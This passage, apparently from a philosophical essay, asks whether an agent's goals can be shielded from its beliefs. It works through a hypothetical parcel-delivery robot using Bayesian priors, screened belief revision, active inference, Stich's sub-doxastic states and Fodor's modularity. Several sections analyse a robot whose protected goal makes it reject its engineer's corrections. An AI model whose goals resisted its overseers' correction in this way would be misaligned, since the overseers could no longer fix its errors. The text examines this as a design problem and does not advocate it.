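A designer could still insulate the underlying desire by building it into the robot from the start, so that no belief has to trigger it and beliefs act only at the later stages. A belief that the delivery had little value could still stop the robot from choosing it. Paglieri and Castelfranchi leave open whether this choice requires beliefs about value or whether preferences alone could be enough. If preferences are enough, the news about the junk mail has no effect on a robot that prefers every parcel delivered.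 Their model describes how goals depend on beliefs in an ordinary reasoning agent, but does not prove that an agent must work this way.

### Certainty

Now suppose the designer writes the goal as a belief. The robot takes the parcel wherever it thinks the engineer wants it to go, and the designer enters as its starting belief the hypothesis H, that the engineer wants it taken to number 12. When the robot receives some evidence E, it updates by Bayes' rule:

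P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not-H) P(not-H)]

If P(H) is 1, then P(not-H) is 0 and the second term in the denominator vanishes. The fraction becomes P(E | H) divided by itself, so P(H | E) is 1 however much better not-H would have explained the evidence. If P(E | H) is 0, the fraction is 0/0 and the rule gives no answer. Such a robot also escapes Lewis's proof if it is equally certain that its goal is good, but only because it can learn nothing more on the subject.

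A prior just short of 1 behaves quite differently. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.999999 for H, then observes that the order form has 21 on it, that the customer at number 21 has a receipt, and that the resident of number 12 has ordered nothing. Suppose also that each observation is 1000 times as probable if the engineer meant number 21 as it is if H is true, and that none affects the strength of the others. Each one then divides the odds in favour of H by 1000.

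| | Odds for H | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 999,999 to 1 | 0.999999 |
| After one observation | About 1000 to 1 | 0.999 |
| After two | About 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| After three | About 1 to 1000 | 0.001 |

Three observations are enough to reverse a belief that looked almost certain. More nines would only raise the number of observations required.

Certainty makes a robot ignore true evidence and can also make it misread that evidence. Suppose the robot gives H a probability of 1, and gives a probability of 1 in 1000 that a hacker controls its radio. It then receives a message in which the engineer corrects the address to number 21. The robot estimates that an engineer who wanted number 12 would send this message about once in a million times, and that a hacker would send it once in a hundred. Because the robot can't conclude that the engineer wanted number 21, it must attribute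 the message to either a very unlikely slip or a hacker. Its probability that a hacker controls the radio rises from 0.1 per cent to about 91 per cent. The engineer's correction has given the robot a false belief about its radio, and the robot may now disregard later messages about road conditions as well.

### A protected core

Another way to protect a belief is to reject new information that contradicts it. The standard logic of belief revision, known as AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, treats an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences and sets conditions for changing it. One condition, called success, requires the agent to accept every new sentence and give up whatever conflicts with it. Makinson later proposed screened revision, which drops this condition. As described in *Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001), the designer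 marks some sentences as immune. The agent revises its beliefs in the usual way if the new sentence is consistent with the immune sentences that the agent currently believes, and otherwise leaves its beliefs unchanged.

If the sentence "the parcel goes to number 12" is in the robot's core, the robot rejects the engineer's correction without having to invent a hacker to explain it. It may still reject too much. If the engineer says in one sentence that the parcel goes to number 21 and that the bridge is out, the sentence as a whole contradicts the core, so the robot rejects the news about the bridge along with the address. Hansson and colleagues give a similar example, the claim that Australia has both a living dinosaur and a living tree of a species from the dinosaurs' time. An agent that finds the dinosaur incredible may reject the whole claim, though it would find the tree believable on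 its own. Splitting messages into parts would help, but only where the parts can be cleanly separated.

Repeating the message doesn't help the engineer either. *On the Logic of Iterated Non-prioritised Revision* (Booth, 2005) studies what happens when messages keep arriving and the core stays fixed. The agent rejects a sentence that contradicts the core, however many times it arrives. Booth thinks this is reasonable if one source is repeating itself, but grants that one might expect repetition to weaken a core belief until it leaves the core. The order form, the receipt and the resident of number 12 are different sources, but an agent with a fixed core treats them as it would one engineer saying the same thing three times.

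Booth also gives the agent a separate operation that revises the core itself, because information the agent at first rejected may later become credible. A six-year-old tells his parent that he had lunch at school with King Gustav. The parent dismisses the story, then sees on the television news that the king made a surprise visit to a local school. If the parent's disbelief belonged to a fixed core, the parent would keep rejecting the story. Revising the core lets the parent accept it, and would let the engineer correct the address.

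Anyone who can send a message that changes the core can then revise the goal. A password might keep strangers out, but the robot still couldn't tell whether someone who knows it is making a correction or another typing error. A screen that can never open would make the engineer's first mistake permanent, but if it can open, it protects the goal only as well as the robot controls who opens it.

### Preferences as predictions

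Active inference, the theory that treats an animal's preferred body temperature as a probability distribution, seems to do without a separate category of goals, because preferences enter as prior expectations. When an agent compares plans, it considers how probable their likely results are under these expectations, and also how much it would learn from each plan. If neither road has anything to teach the robot, it can score a plan on the preference part alone:

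score(plan) = Σ Q(o | plan) × ln C(o)

Here Q is the robot's actual forecast of each observation o, C is the preference distribution, and ln is the natural logarithm. The best plan has the highest score, which is the one closest to zero. If C gives "delivered" a probability of 0.99 and "not delivered" 0.01, then with the original chances of success, 0.9 and 0.7, the bridge road scores −0.47 and the ring road −1.39. After the report that the bridge is out, the scores are −4.38 and −1.85, so the robot turns round. The report changed Q but not C, whose logarithm plays the same role here as the value v in the expected value formula.

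This works only if C does not learn from experience the way Q does. Suppose the robot fails most of its deliveries for a month, and C drifts towards that record until "delivered" has a probability of 0.3. Failure is now the more probable observation under C, so the robot will choose whichever road is more likely to lead to a failed delivery.

*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) raises the general objection that theories which explain both perception and action as ways to reduce the mismatch between expectation and reality lose the distinction between believing and wanting, which have opposite directions of fit. If C changes in response to evidence, as beliefs do, it drifts and stops working as a goal, but if it is exempt from such change, it lacks the feature that made it reasonable to call it a belief.

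Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) reply in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* that "belief" is a technical term here for any probability distribution in the model. Models of decision-making keep the preference distribution, C, separate from the distributions that represent what the agent takes to be the case, and C plays the part of a desire. This answers the charge of confusion, but it also means accepting that the goal is not a belief in the ordinary sense. Active inference of this kind is therefore a new notation for storing goals and beliefs separately, and C is protected from revision because the modeller has excluded it from learning.

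Accounts of bodily movement within the same theory offer a different answer. On this view, the brain moves an arm by predicting that the arm is moving and briefly giving little weight to the sensory evidence that it isn't. The prediction survives long enough for the muscles to make it true. This is plausible for a movement that takes half a second, but the robot would have to discount true evidence throughout a month of failed deliveries. If it gave that evidence any weight at all, the prediction would eventually give way, as the prior of 0.999999 did.

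Self-predictive accounts of agency treat the choice of action as a prediction too. When the robot decides on the bridge road, it believes that it will take that road, and the belief comes true because the motors carry out whatever the robot expects itself to do. A designer might then try to express the goal solely as a raised probability of success. Suppose the chance of delivering the parcel is 0.9 by the bridge and 0.7 by the other road, and the robot is undecided between them, so its overall probability of success is 0.8. The designer raises this to 0.85 and lets the other beliefs adjust. They become consistent if the robot gives itself a 75 per cent chance of taking the bridge.

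That is an improvement, but the robot should take the bridge with certainty. If the designer raises the probability of success to 0.95, no choice of road can achieve that, so the robot has to become more optimistic about the roads themselves. This is the wishful thinking Boella and colleagues warn against.

A proposed repair replaces the fixed number with a slight upward pressure on the probability of success. Evidence keeps the robot's beliefs about the roads nearly in place, but its belief about which road it will take can move freely, because the robot does whatever it firmly expects to do. The pressure therefore moves that belief almost all the way to the bridge road and barely changes the others, and a weaker pressure distorts them less. Evidence about the roads can't remove the pressure, because the pressure is not one of the robot's beliefs. The proposal is still informal, and such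 an agent might settle on a mediocre plan because it never considers a better one that would require changing many beliefs at once.

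## Sub-doxastic states, which shape beliefs without being beliefs

A steady upward pressure on the probability of success would shape the robot's beliefs without being one of them. Human minds seem to contain many states like that. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, called them sub-doxastic and asked how they differ from beliefs. They carry information and help to cause beliefs, but the person who has them does not believe that information. If reasoning can't reach such a state, a goal of the same kind might survive anything its owner came to believe. Stich wrote only about states that carry information, not about goals.

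### Grammar, dots and pupils

Suppose you show a few sentences to someone with no training in linguistics and teach them to apply the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". They will go on to sort new sentences very consistently, but if you ask how they do it, they will be at a loss. On hearing a sentence, they simply come to believe that it is grammatical. Stich supposes that some mechanism produces this belief with the help of states that store the rules of the speaker's language. (He suspects that speakers don't really store rules, but assumes it to keep the example simple.)

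His next example comes from Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Julesz gave each eye a copy of the same random pattern of black and white dots, on a grid 100 cells square. Identical copies looked flat. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, it seemed to stand in front of the rest if he had moved it towards the nose, and behind the rest if he had moved it towards the ear. Because the dots were random, neither copy alone held any clue to depth. The viewers' visual systems must have measured the mismatch between the two eyes' images, which psychologists call binocular disparity. The viewers believed only that some dots looked nearer, and couldn't say why.

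Hess showed men two photographs of the same woman, identical except that a retoucher had enlarged her pupils in one. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph. They couldn't explain why, and generally couldn't point to any difference between the pictures.

Stich thinks the states in these examples lack two properties of beliefs, the first of which is access to consciousness. A cooperative adult who believes something will usually say so if you ask, and will become aware of the belief when their attention turns to it. Stich treats the unconscious beliefs described by psychoanalysts as cases in which some further mechanism blocks this normal access. Speakers have no such access to the rules of their grammar, since if they did, linguists would find it much easier to write grammars.

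The pupils are a harder case because some of the men might have noticed them if Hess had asked. Stich answers that the question would have caused the men to form a new belief, whereas asking a woman for her mother's maiden name brings to mind something she already believed.

Sub-doxastic states also lack inferential integration. Almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose the mechanism that processes your language stores a rule, r, and you believe that if r holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The stored rule will not lead you to conclude that he is mistaken, though you probably would if you also believed r, even wrongly. Similarly, if a man notices that a woman's earlobes are enlarged in a photograph, but only his visual system registers that her pupils are too, he will not infer that several of her features are enlarged.

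Stich allows that sub-doxastic states help to produce some beliefs. The stored rule contributes to beliefs about which sentences are grammatical and what other people have said, and the disparity state contributes to beliefs about which dots look nearer. But each leads to only a narrow range of beliefs, and beliefs may have even less influence on sub-doxastic states. An expert or an instrument reading could lead you to believe that a dot falls slightly nearer the nose on your left retina than on your right. But Stich thinks that probably no belief could lead by inference to the visual state that carries the same information.

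### Harman's wider notion of belief

Gilbert Harman had already argued that all these states are beliefs. In *Thought* (Harman 1973), he defines mental states by their role in a functional system, and he thinks that states early in perception have the role of beliefs. Stich reconstructs Harman's argument in four steps.

1. Perceiving depth is a kind of inference. The perceiver uses cues such as overlapping surfaces to work out where objects are, much as a computer works out an answer.
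2. The inference starts from the stimulation of the retina, because there is no more basic level of visual experience for it to start from.
3. Only beliefs can enter into inference.
4. So the stimulations, and all the states that the perceiver infers from them, are beliefs.

Stich largely agrees with steps 1 and 2, though he thinks they depend on how closely perception resembles ordinary reasoning, which psychologists will have to find out. He rejects step 3, saying that if perception turns out to involve inference, we will have learned that inference can involve states other than beliefs.

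This dispute is about more than the word "belief". If Harman extends the word to retinal stimulations, psychologists will need a new one for the states that people can report and reason with, because those states behave differently. Harman also has trouble saying what the perceiver believes. It can't be that her retina is receiving a certain stimulation, since he admits that most perceivers know nothing about that. He suggests that the content may be impossible to put into words. Stich replies that finding the words wouldn't help. We are sure that the perceiver has no belief about her retina because she couldn't report it and could hardly use it in reasoning, and the same would be true of any other belief Harman proposed.

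Stich seems to have the stronger argument, but it creates a problem for anyone who hopes to protect a goal. If inference can involve states that are not beliefs, then reasoning might change a goal even if the goal is not a belief. Whether it can depends on which inferences can lead to the goal.

### When access and integration come apart

Stich suspected that access and integration go together for a reason, but he had no explanation. Smithies (2012), in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, asks what we should say when a state has one without the other. He starts from the different demands that rationality places on beliefs and subdoxastic states. In a later post, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, he writes that people aren't irrational just because their language system represents a principle of syntax that they believe to be false. Believing the principle while also believing it to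 be false would be irrational. To find what explains this difference, Smithies varies the Chomsky example in two ways.

In one version, you have access to r without integration. If you consider whether r holds, you consciously judge that it does. You also believe that if r holds, Chomsky is mistaken, yet you have no tendency to infer that he is. Smithies finds this irrational. He counts your representation of r as a belief because it commits you to the conclusion.

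In the other version, you have integration without access. You infer from r that Chomsky is mistaken, but you would not judge r to be true if you considered it. This also looks irrational, because you are drawing a conclusion from something you wouldn't accept. The representation doesn't rationally commit you to the conclusion, so Smithies counts it as sub-doxastic.

He concludes that only conscious access distinguishes beliefs from sub-doxastic states. To believe something is to be disposed to judge it consciously. Rationality requires us to integrate our beliefs, but a state can be a belief without being integrated.

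Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, objects that the examples leave out too much, including why you fail to draw the inference in the version with access. Something may be interfering with it. People with Capgras delusion, for example, believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse, and they tend to keep this belief apart from the rest of their thinking. Malmgren thinks an impairment is probably preventing the belief from being integrated as it otherwise would be. If an impairment is also isolating r, your failure to infer does seem irrational. But if the normal design of the mind provides no path from r to the conclusion, she doubts that rationality requires you to draw it, since you could do so only by substantially reconfiguring your mind.

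Ordinary beliefs are also less integrated than Stich's description suggests. Marley-Payne points out in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* that you may be unable to think of a four-letter English word ending in E-N-Y, even though you can spell "deny" as soon as you're asked. He concludes that a belief needs to be integrated with enough other beliefs, but not all of them.

If Smithies is right, a goal is sub-doxastic when the agent could not become aware of it, whether or not the agent's beliefs can revise it. A goal that the agent could state on request would not qualify, even if no belief could change it. We therefore could not tell whether a goal resists revision from the fact that it is sub-doxastic. Anyone interested in resistance to revision should keep Stich's criterion of integration, whichever of them has the better account of belief.

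Malmgren's distinction between interference and design also applies here. The protected core from the logic of belief revision works by interference, so if the rule that rejects the engineer's correction fails, the correction gets through. A goal that no inference could lead to would be protected by design, so it would not depend on such a rule.

### The case for a sub-doxastic goal, and the case against

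Suppose a robot holds its goal of delivering the parcel in the way that a speaker holds r. There is a short argument that this would protect the goal from revision.

1. Reasoning from a new belief can revise a goal only if some inference leads from the belief to the state that carries the goal.
2. If that state is as isolated as Stich takes binocular disparity to be, no inference does.
3. So reasoning from a new belief cannot revise the goal.

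A linguist might convince you that r is not a rule of your language, and you would presumably go on speaking as before. The robot could likewise accept that the parcel is junk mail, or that the engineer meant number 21, and still have the goal of delivering it to number 12.

The argument covers only changes made by reasoning. Children build up their grammar gradually as they acquire a language, so these states respond to experience, though not through the speaker's beliefs. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), the philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies infer how the underlying knowledge is organised from how speakers gain, lose and revise their understanding of words. If training adjusted the robot's goal state directly, the robot could lose its goal without making any inference.

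A more serious difficulty is that a goal isolated in this way could hardly function as a goal. Evans illustrates the point with a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. What we might call the rat's belief that the food is poisonous only ever leads it to avoid the food. A person with the same belief might keep the food away from their family, take tiny, increasing doses to build up a tolerance, or eat just enough to get sick and avoid an obligation. In Crispin Wright's summary of Evans, the person's belief is "at the service of indefinitely many potential projects". Evans thought a speaker's grasp of grammar was more like the rat's state, since it serves only speaking and understanding.

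Evans's test for beliefs, that they have to work with many different goals, can be reversed to test for goals, which have to work with many different beliefs. To deliver the parcel, the robot may need to take into account that the bridge is out, that the customer gets home after six, or that another van is already going to Mill Lane. Its designer can't list all such beliefs in advance. Wright raised a similar doubt about the idea that speakers have beliefs about the rules that give sentences their meanings. Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, quotes him asking what else a speaker would do with these supposed beliefs if the speaker's desires were different. For a goal, we can ask what else the agent would do if its beliefs were different. If it would do nothing else, the state is closer to a reflex than to a goal.

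*Pleasure and Desire* makes a similar distinction within desire. On this account, a desire includes an automatic urge to move, which leads to action unless something inhibits it. Decisions instead involve another part of the desire, which represents how good or bad the options are and interacts with beliefs about means and likelihoods. A robot with only the urge might turn left whenever it saw the sign for Mill Lane, even if the lane was flooded.

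So a designer seems to face a dilemma. If the goal is isolated enough that new beliefs can't revise it, the robot can't plan with it, and if it is integrated enough for planning, new beliefs can presumably revise it.

### Isolation in one direction

The dilemma assumes that if a goal can combine with many beliefs, many beliefs can also change it. Stich describes these two connections separately, and one does not imply the other.

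| State | What it can help to produce | What can change it by inference |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary belief | Almost any other belief | Almost any other belief |
| A stored rule of grammar | Beliefs about sentences and about what people have said | Few beliefs, if any |
| A state that records binocular disparity | Beliefs about what looks nearer | Probably no beliefs |
| A goal isolated in one direction | Plans that draw on almost any belief about means | No beliefs |

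The delivery robot's value of 10 belongs in the last row. *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu, 2008) defends a strong Humean theory of human motivation. Desires in this theory are much like the robot's value, because the theory adds that reasoning can change a desire only if its premises include a desire.

Clear human examples are harder to find. Marley-Payne imagines a man, Ben, who learns that roadworks have closed the bridge on his way to work. Ben tells everyone that he will take the long way round, and then sets off by the old route. Whatever steers him is more than a crude habit, because he brings his dry cleaning, knowing that only the old route passes the cleaner's, and goes by way of the deli if he fancies a bagel. His internal picture of the route therefore serves many purposes, but the news about the roadworks has not changed it. However, Ben is fictional, the state is a picture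 of the roads and not a goal, and Marley-Payne supposes that a few wasted trips would correct it. Malmgren thinks that people do have mental states that are significantly integrated with their attitudes, even though they can neither become aware of these states nor revise them directly by deliberating. She mentions this only in passing and gives no example.

One-way isolation escapes the dilemma, but the resulting goal is no longer sub-doxastic in Stich's sense, because the states he describes have few connections in either direction. The grammar and disparity examples make it plausible that a mind can contain states that reasoning does not alter, but they give no reason to think such a state could also serve a general planner.

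Even one-way isolation might not be enough, because Sinhababu's condition allows a belief to change a desire with the help of another desire. If the robot also wants to have only worthwhile goals, its belief that the delivery is worthless might lead it to stop wanting the delivery. To prevent this, the designer would have to block reasoning that starts from beliefs and desires together, or give the robot no other final goal.

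A different problem arises if the robot can think about itself. Since its planner reads the goal, the robot may well form a belief about it, such as "I am trying to get this parcel to number 12". Stich's account of the pupils suggests that this belief is a new state alongside the original, and the robot can revise it like any other belief. If the planner keeps reading the original, a mistaken revision only makes the robot wrong about its own goal. But because the robot can reason about the belief and not about the original, it might start to plan from the belief. Any revision would then change what the robot does, and the original would no longer guide the planner even though its content stayed the same. The designer therefore has to protect both the goal and its link to the planner.

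### Whether an isolated goal belongs to the agent

One might object that a state an agent can neither report nor reason about is a mechanism inside the agent rather than the agent's goal. Philosophers have long asked what makes a mental state someone's own. In *Reasons and Passions*, Scanlon credits an article by Harry Frankfurt with reviving interest in when a mental state "belongs" to a person. *Agency and Alienation* takes up David Velleman's related problem of "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

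In *The fragmented mind*, Drayson says that we can attribute a state that someone can't put into words either to the whole person or to some part of them. Vision scientists do the latter when they say that the visual system makes assumptions about disparity. For some states that guide action, attributing the state to a part seems better. Smithies describes an illusion in which people misjudge the size of a coin, yet open their fingers to the right width when they reach for it. It would be odd to say that they know the coin's true size when this information only controls their grip.

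But desires that people never report also help to explain what they do. Smithies notes that everyday explanations of action appeal to unconscious desires and intentions, though people could perhaps report many of these if asked. Marley-Payne describes a rally from the 2006 Wimbledon final in which Roger Federer hit three backhands down the line to keep Rafael Nadal on one side of the court, then two hard shots to the other side. Nadal scrambled to return a weak, short ball, and Federer won the point. The rally was too fast for conscious deliberation, yet Federer's choice of shots depended on what he knew about Nadal, who was exceptionally quick, and it is natural to say that Federer himself was trying to pull Nadal out of position.

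The tennis player's aim and the state that guides the fingers differ in how much else they are connected to. In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) make a general case for judging whether a motive is a person's own by such connections. They consider people who do the right thing against their conscious moral convictions. We can still praise these people for it, which would make little sense if the motives weren't their own. On this account, praise depends on how well the motive is integrated with the person's whole personality, and conscious endorsement does not settle whether praise is due. Arpaly and Schroeder's later book, *In Praise of Desire*, describes desires for things wanted for their own sake as brain states that commonly affect feeling, attention and learning as well as action.

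This answers the objection for goals that an agent can't report, but not for goals isolated in both directions, which lack the connections that make a desire the agent's own. A goal isolated in only one direction has a better claim to being the agent's own, because it directs the agent's plans and could also direct its attention and learning. However, Arpaly and Schroeder's 1999 account also requires that a motive not conflict with the person's other deep-seated states. If the robot becomes thoroughly convinced that its deliveries are worthless, its goal conflicts more with its beliefs. By this standard, the goal can then become less the robot's own, even though the goal itself hasn't changed.

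An agent can plan around a mechanism that it can't change. Someone who gags on a medicine can't argue the reflex away, but can hold their nose and swallow. Suppose the delivery goal is only a tendency in the steering that pulls the robot towards number 12, and the planner has come to aim at number 21. The robot could learn to correct for the pull and deliver the parcel to number 21, with the mechanism unchanged. The goal may therefore fail to control the robot, which matters even to a designer who doesn't care whose goal it is.

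## Informational encapsulation and whether goals can have it

Nothing you know can stop your gag reflex. Similarly, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out, you will blink if an old friend jabs a finger at your face fast enough, even if you are certain he would never poke you in the eye. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that much of perception is also unaffected by our beliefs, a property he called informational encapsulation. If a process as complicated as vision can have this property, perhaps the process that sets an agent's goals can too.

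### Fodor's definition

Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, compares an encapsulated system to a special-purpose computer with its own database. While it works, the system can use only that database and current sensory input, so it cannot use at least some of the information held elsewhere in the mind.

Reflexes are encapsulated too, but they involve no inference, because the stimulus sets off the response directly. Vision does require inference, because the light reaching the eye is compatible with many arrangements of objects and the visual system must add information of its own to settle on one. Fodor claims that it takes this information from a restricted store, not from everything the viewer knows.

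Fodor's shortest argument for this is that illusions persist. The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two horizontal lines of equal length. One has fins that fold back over the line, like a double-headed arrow, and the other has fins that spread outwards. The line with the spreading fins looks longer. It still looks longer after you measure both lines with a ruler, and wanting the illusion to disappear doesn't help. Fodor thinks this is good design, since an animal that saw what it expected or hoped to see would soon die.

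Measuring the lines with a ruler does change what you believe about their lengths, but not how they look. An encapsulated system therefore doesn't have to control the beliefs that draw on it, and an encapsulated source of motivation likewise might not control what an agent does.

### Information going in and coming out

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), Fodor listed nine typical features of mental modules and treated encapsulation as more or less essential. Encapsulation is easy to confuse with three of the other features.

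Encapsulation concerns the information going into a system, whereas limited central access concerns the information coming out. Limited central access resembles speakers' lack of access to the rules of their grammar.

Domain specificity concerns the range of questions a system answers. Someone choosing a chess move answers a narrow question, but may draw on beliefs about almost anything, including what the opponent expects them to do. A system can therefore be domain-specific without being encapsulated.

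An encapsulated system doesn't have to be innate. An innate system develops on a built-in schedule, triggered by experience rather than learned from it. But the philosopher Peter Carruthers reports in *Moderately Massive Modularity* that some psychologists think human minds become modular largely through experience. If so, a grandmaster's knowledge of chess might be as modular as a child's knowledge of language. Similarly, an agent that starts without an encapsulated goal might acquire one through experience.

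An insulated goal needs a particular combination of the two directions of flow.

| | The rest of the mind can read it | The rest of the mind cannot read it |
|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs can affect it** | An ordinary belief | The process by which a sugar pill relieves pain |
| **Beliefs cannot affect it** | An insulated goal | The early stages of vision |

The planner must be able to read the goal, but the agent need not be conscious of it. Stich's sub-doxastic states, which are inferentially isolated, mostly belong with early vision.

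Strictly speaking, the rows of the table describe what the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn called cognitive impenetrability, which means that beliefs and desires don't directly influence a system. Encapsulation is stricter because it excludes all outside information. If you watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", you will probably hear "da". If hearing and vision are separate systems, this effect shows that hearing isn't encapsulated, but your beliefs may still be unable to affect it. An insulated goal only needs to be impenetrable to beliefs, so it can still be unstable in other ways. For example, a robot's goal could be impenetrable but very unreliable if it changed with the robot's battery voltage.

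### Beliefs as input to an encapsulated goal

A goal that beliefs could not reach at all would be useless for planning. Carruthers points out that encapsulation limits what a system can draw on while it works, but not what it can receive as input. He uses this distinction to defend the idea that people have a module for working out what others think.

Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny objected that almost any fact can bear on whether someone is lying. If Max's confederate claims to have drawn money from their London bank today, Max might doubt him because it is a public holiday there, because the city had a blackout, or because someone saw him in New York at lunchtime. Carruthers replies that the module needs no information about holidays. It can store the general principle that people know whether they have recently done something noteworthy, while other systems work out whether the confederate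 withdrew the money. If the module receives the answer "no" from them, it can conclude that he is lying.

The delivery robot could keep its values in an evaluator separate from its world model. The world model uses everything the robot knows to predict where each road will lead, and passes a description of the outcome to the evaluator. The evaluator's database has a single entry, which gives 10 to any outcome in which the parcel is at 12 Mill Lane. News about the bridge changes the predictions and so the plan, but news that the parcel is junk mail doesn't change the score, because the evaluator has no entry for junk mail.

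A drawback of encapsulation is that the goal depends on how the world model describes things. If the robot comes to classify a parcel dropped down the drain outside number 12 as "at 12 Mill Lane", the evaluator will give that outcome a value of 10 too. The robot's world model may include the fact that nobody can use a parcel in a drain, but that fact is outside the evaluator's database. Encapsulation protects the rule that assigns values to descriptions, but a change in the descriptions can still change what the robot pursues.

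### The argument from central systems

Fodor held that perception and language are encapsulated but thinking is not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* includes decision-making among his unencapsulated "central" systems, which suggests that goals are not encapsulated either. His argument is about belief, but it is easy to extend to goals.

1. Central systems decide what to believe.
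2. Anything an agent knows may turn out to be relevant to what it should believe. Fodor calls this property isotropy, and remarks that botany might constrain astronomy if only we could see how to connect them.
3. How well the evidence supports a belief also depends on features of the whole belief system, such as its simplicity. Fodor calls this property "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine.
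4. An encapsulated system does not have access to enough information for a process with these two properties.
5. So central systems are not encapsulated.
6. Central systems also choose and weigh goals.
7. So goals are not encapsulated.

Carruthers disputes steps 2 and 3. Fodor's examples come from the history of science, where researchers spend years arguing with one another and keep written records of their data and reasoning. A community's ability to connect botany with astronomy over a lifetime is poor evidence about what one person's mind does in a few seconds. Someone deciding whether a shop is open, for example, doesn't survey all their beliefs first.

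This is a good reply to the idea that ordinary thinking weighs whole belief systems, but a weaker objection to isotropy, which requires only that any belief could become relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, in discussing a related argument, that a system can have access to an entire database without searching all of it. According to the entry, it is hard to deny that central processes are at least relatively global, and Fodor's argument needs no more than that. The entry also describes step 4 as close to a conceptual truth.

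Step 6 is the weakest, because "choosing a goal" covers several processes. Fodor's own example of unencapsulated thought is a chess player, whose move depends on his beliefs about the game and on whether he is trying to win, trying to lose or just fooling around. The example shows that choosing a move draws on both beliefs and goals, but not that whatever makes the player want to win draws on his beliefs. Choosing an instrumental goal, such as capturing a bishop, is certainly global, since any fact about the position or the opponent might count against it. But a system can draw on any of its beliefs to choose means and still take its final goal from a source it cannot rewrite.

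Whether setting a final goal is also global depends on the dispute about Hume. Fodor argues that belief is unencapsulated because confirmation, the support that evidence gives to a belief, is isotropic and Quinean. If Humeans are right that nothing confirms or refutes a final goal, his argument does not apply to final goals. If final goals should instead depend on beliefs about what is good, it does apply, because almost any fact might bear on what is good. Even then, it might be easy to build an agent that does not reason this way.

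### Modules that produce desires

Besides criticizing Fodor's argument, Carruthers thinks that many central processes are modular and that some modules produce desires. A "social status" module, for example, might make people want whatever is likely to raise their own or their family's standing in their society. What they do about it would depend on their beliefs and other desires.

This seems to be the sort of encapsulated motivation that step 7 rules out, but such a module would not hold any particular desire fixed. Carruthers uses it to explain how a pilot could come to want to crash his plane into an enemy ship. In a society that gives the highest honour to those who make the greatest sacrifices, a mechanism that normally helps people survive and reproduce can produce a desire to die. If the pilot learned that his society now despised such attacks, the mechanism would presumably stop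 producing that desire, because it would apply the same rule for turning social facts into desires to his new beliefs.

A designer who wants a stable goal must therefore choose whether to encapsulate a particular goal, such as delivering the parcel to number 12, or a rule for producing goals, such as "want whatever the engineer asks for". The engineer could later correct the address only if the designer had encapsulated the rule.

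Carruthers also weakens the notion of encapsulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later work distinguishes narrow-scope encapsulated systems, which can't draw on any outside information, from wide-scope ones, which just can't draw on all of it. Fodor would count many wide-scope systems as unencapsulated. Wide-scope encapsulation may still be enough for goals, provided that it excludes the right beliefs. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal is encapsulated only in this wide sense. The agent can drop the goal because it believes it has succeeded or can't succeed, but not because it believes the errand is pointless. A designer might well prefer such a goal to one that no belief could end.

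According to the encyclopedia, there is no compelling general argument that human minds contain central modules, and studies of brain damage offer little support for them. The word "module" is also misleading here, because evolutionary psychologists often use it for any mechanism specialised for a certain function. Barrett and Kurzban's *Modularity in Cognition* (2006) treats this specialisation as the central idea and says that critics have failed to engage with it. A mechanism could be specialised for producing desires and still be open to every belief its owner has, so finding one would not show that any desire was insulated from beliefs.

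### Whether perception is encapsulated

If beliefs alter what people see, then perception, Fodor's best example of encapsulation, is not encapsulated, and the case for encapsulated goals loses the example it is modeled on. In *Cognition does not affect perception*, Firestone and Scholl (2016) counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that report such effects, which psychologists call cognitive penetration. These include claims that desirable objects look closer and that a heavy backpack makes hills look steeper. Firestone and Scholl argue that none of this work is convincing.

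In one experiment, participants who had reflected on an unethical action rated the room as darker, on a numerical scale, than participants who had reflected on an ethical one. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment but replaced the numbers with patches of grey. If thinking about wrongdoing makes the world look darker, it should darken the patches as much as the room, and the two effects should cancel out. But participants who had thought about an unethical action still chose a darker patch, so something other than their vision must have affected their answers.

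Firestone and Scholl expose a mistake they call the El Greco fallacy. People once supposed that the painter El Greco made his figures so long because a defect in his eyes stretched everything he saw. But the defect would have stretched his view of the canvas too, so the painted figures would have come out with normal proportions.

The grey-patch test makes the original conclusion about vision hard to defend. But it works only for distortions that would affect the scale and the scene equally, so the other reported effects need their own tests.

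Some critics object to what Firestone and Scholl exclude. Closing your eyes makes the world look dark, but nobody counts this as penetration because it changes only the input to vision, not the processing. Attention is harder to classify. *Changing What You See by Changing What You Know* (2017) argues that attention is a cognitive process, so if the same image looks different to people who attend to it differently, that is at least initial evidence of penetration. This part of the dispute is largely about where the input ends and the processing begins.

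Other researchers disagree about the facts because they define penetration differently. *No Evidence of Narrowly Defined Cognitive Penetrability in Unambiguous Vision* (2017) defines impenetrability as the inability to alter perception consciously and on purpose. *The Critical Trigger for Cognitive Penetration* (2024) assumes that penetration occurs and examines what triggers it. Its opening example is that people differ over what is beautiful, but two people could see a face in exactly the same way and still disagree about whether it is beautiful.

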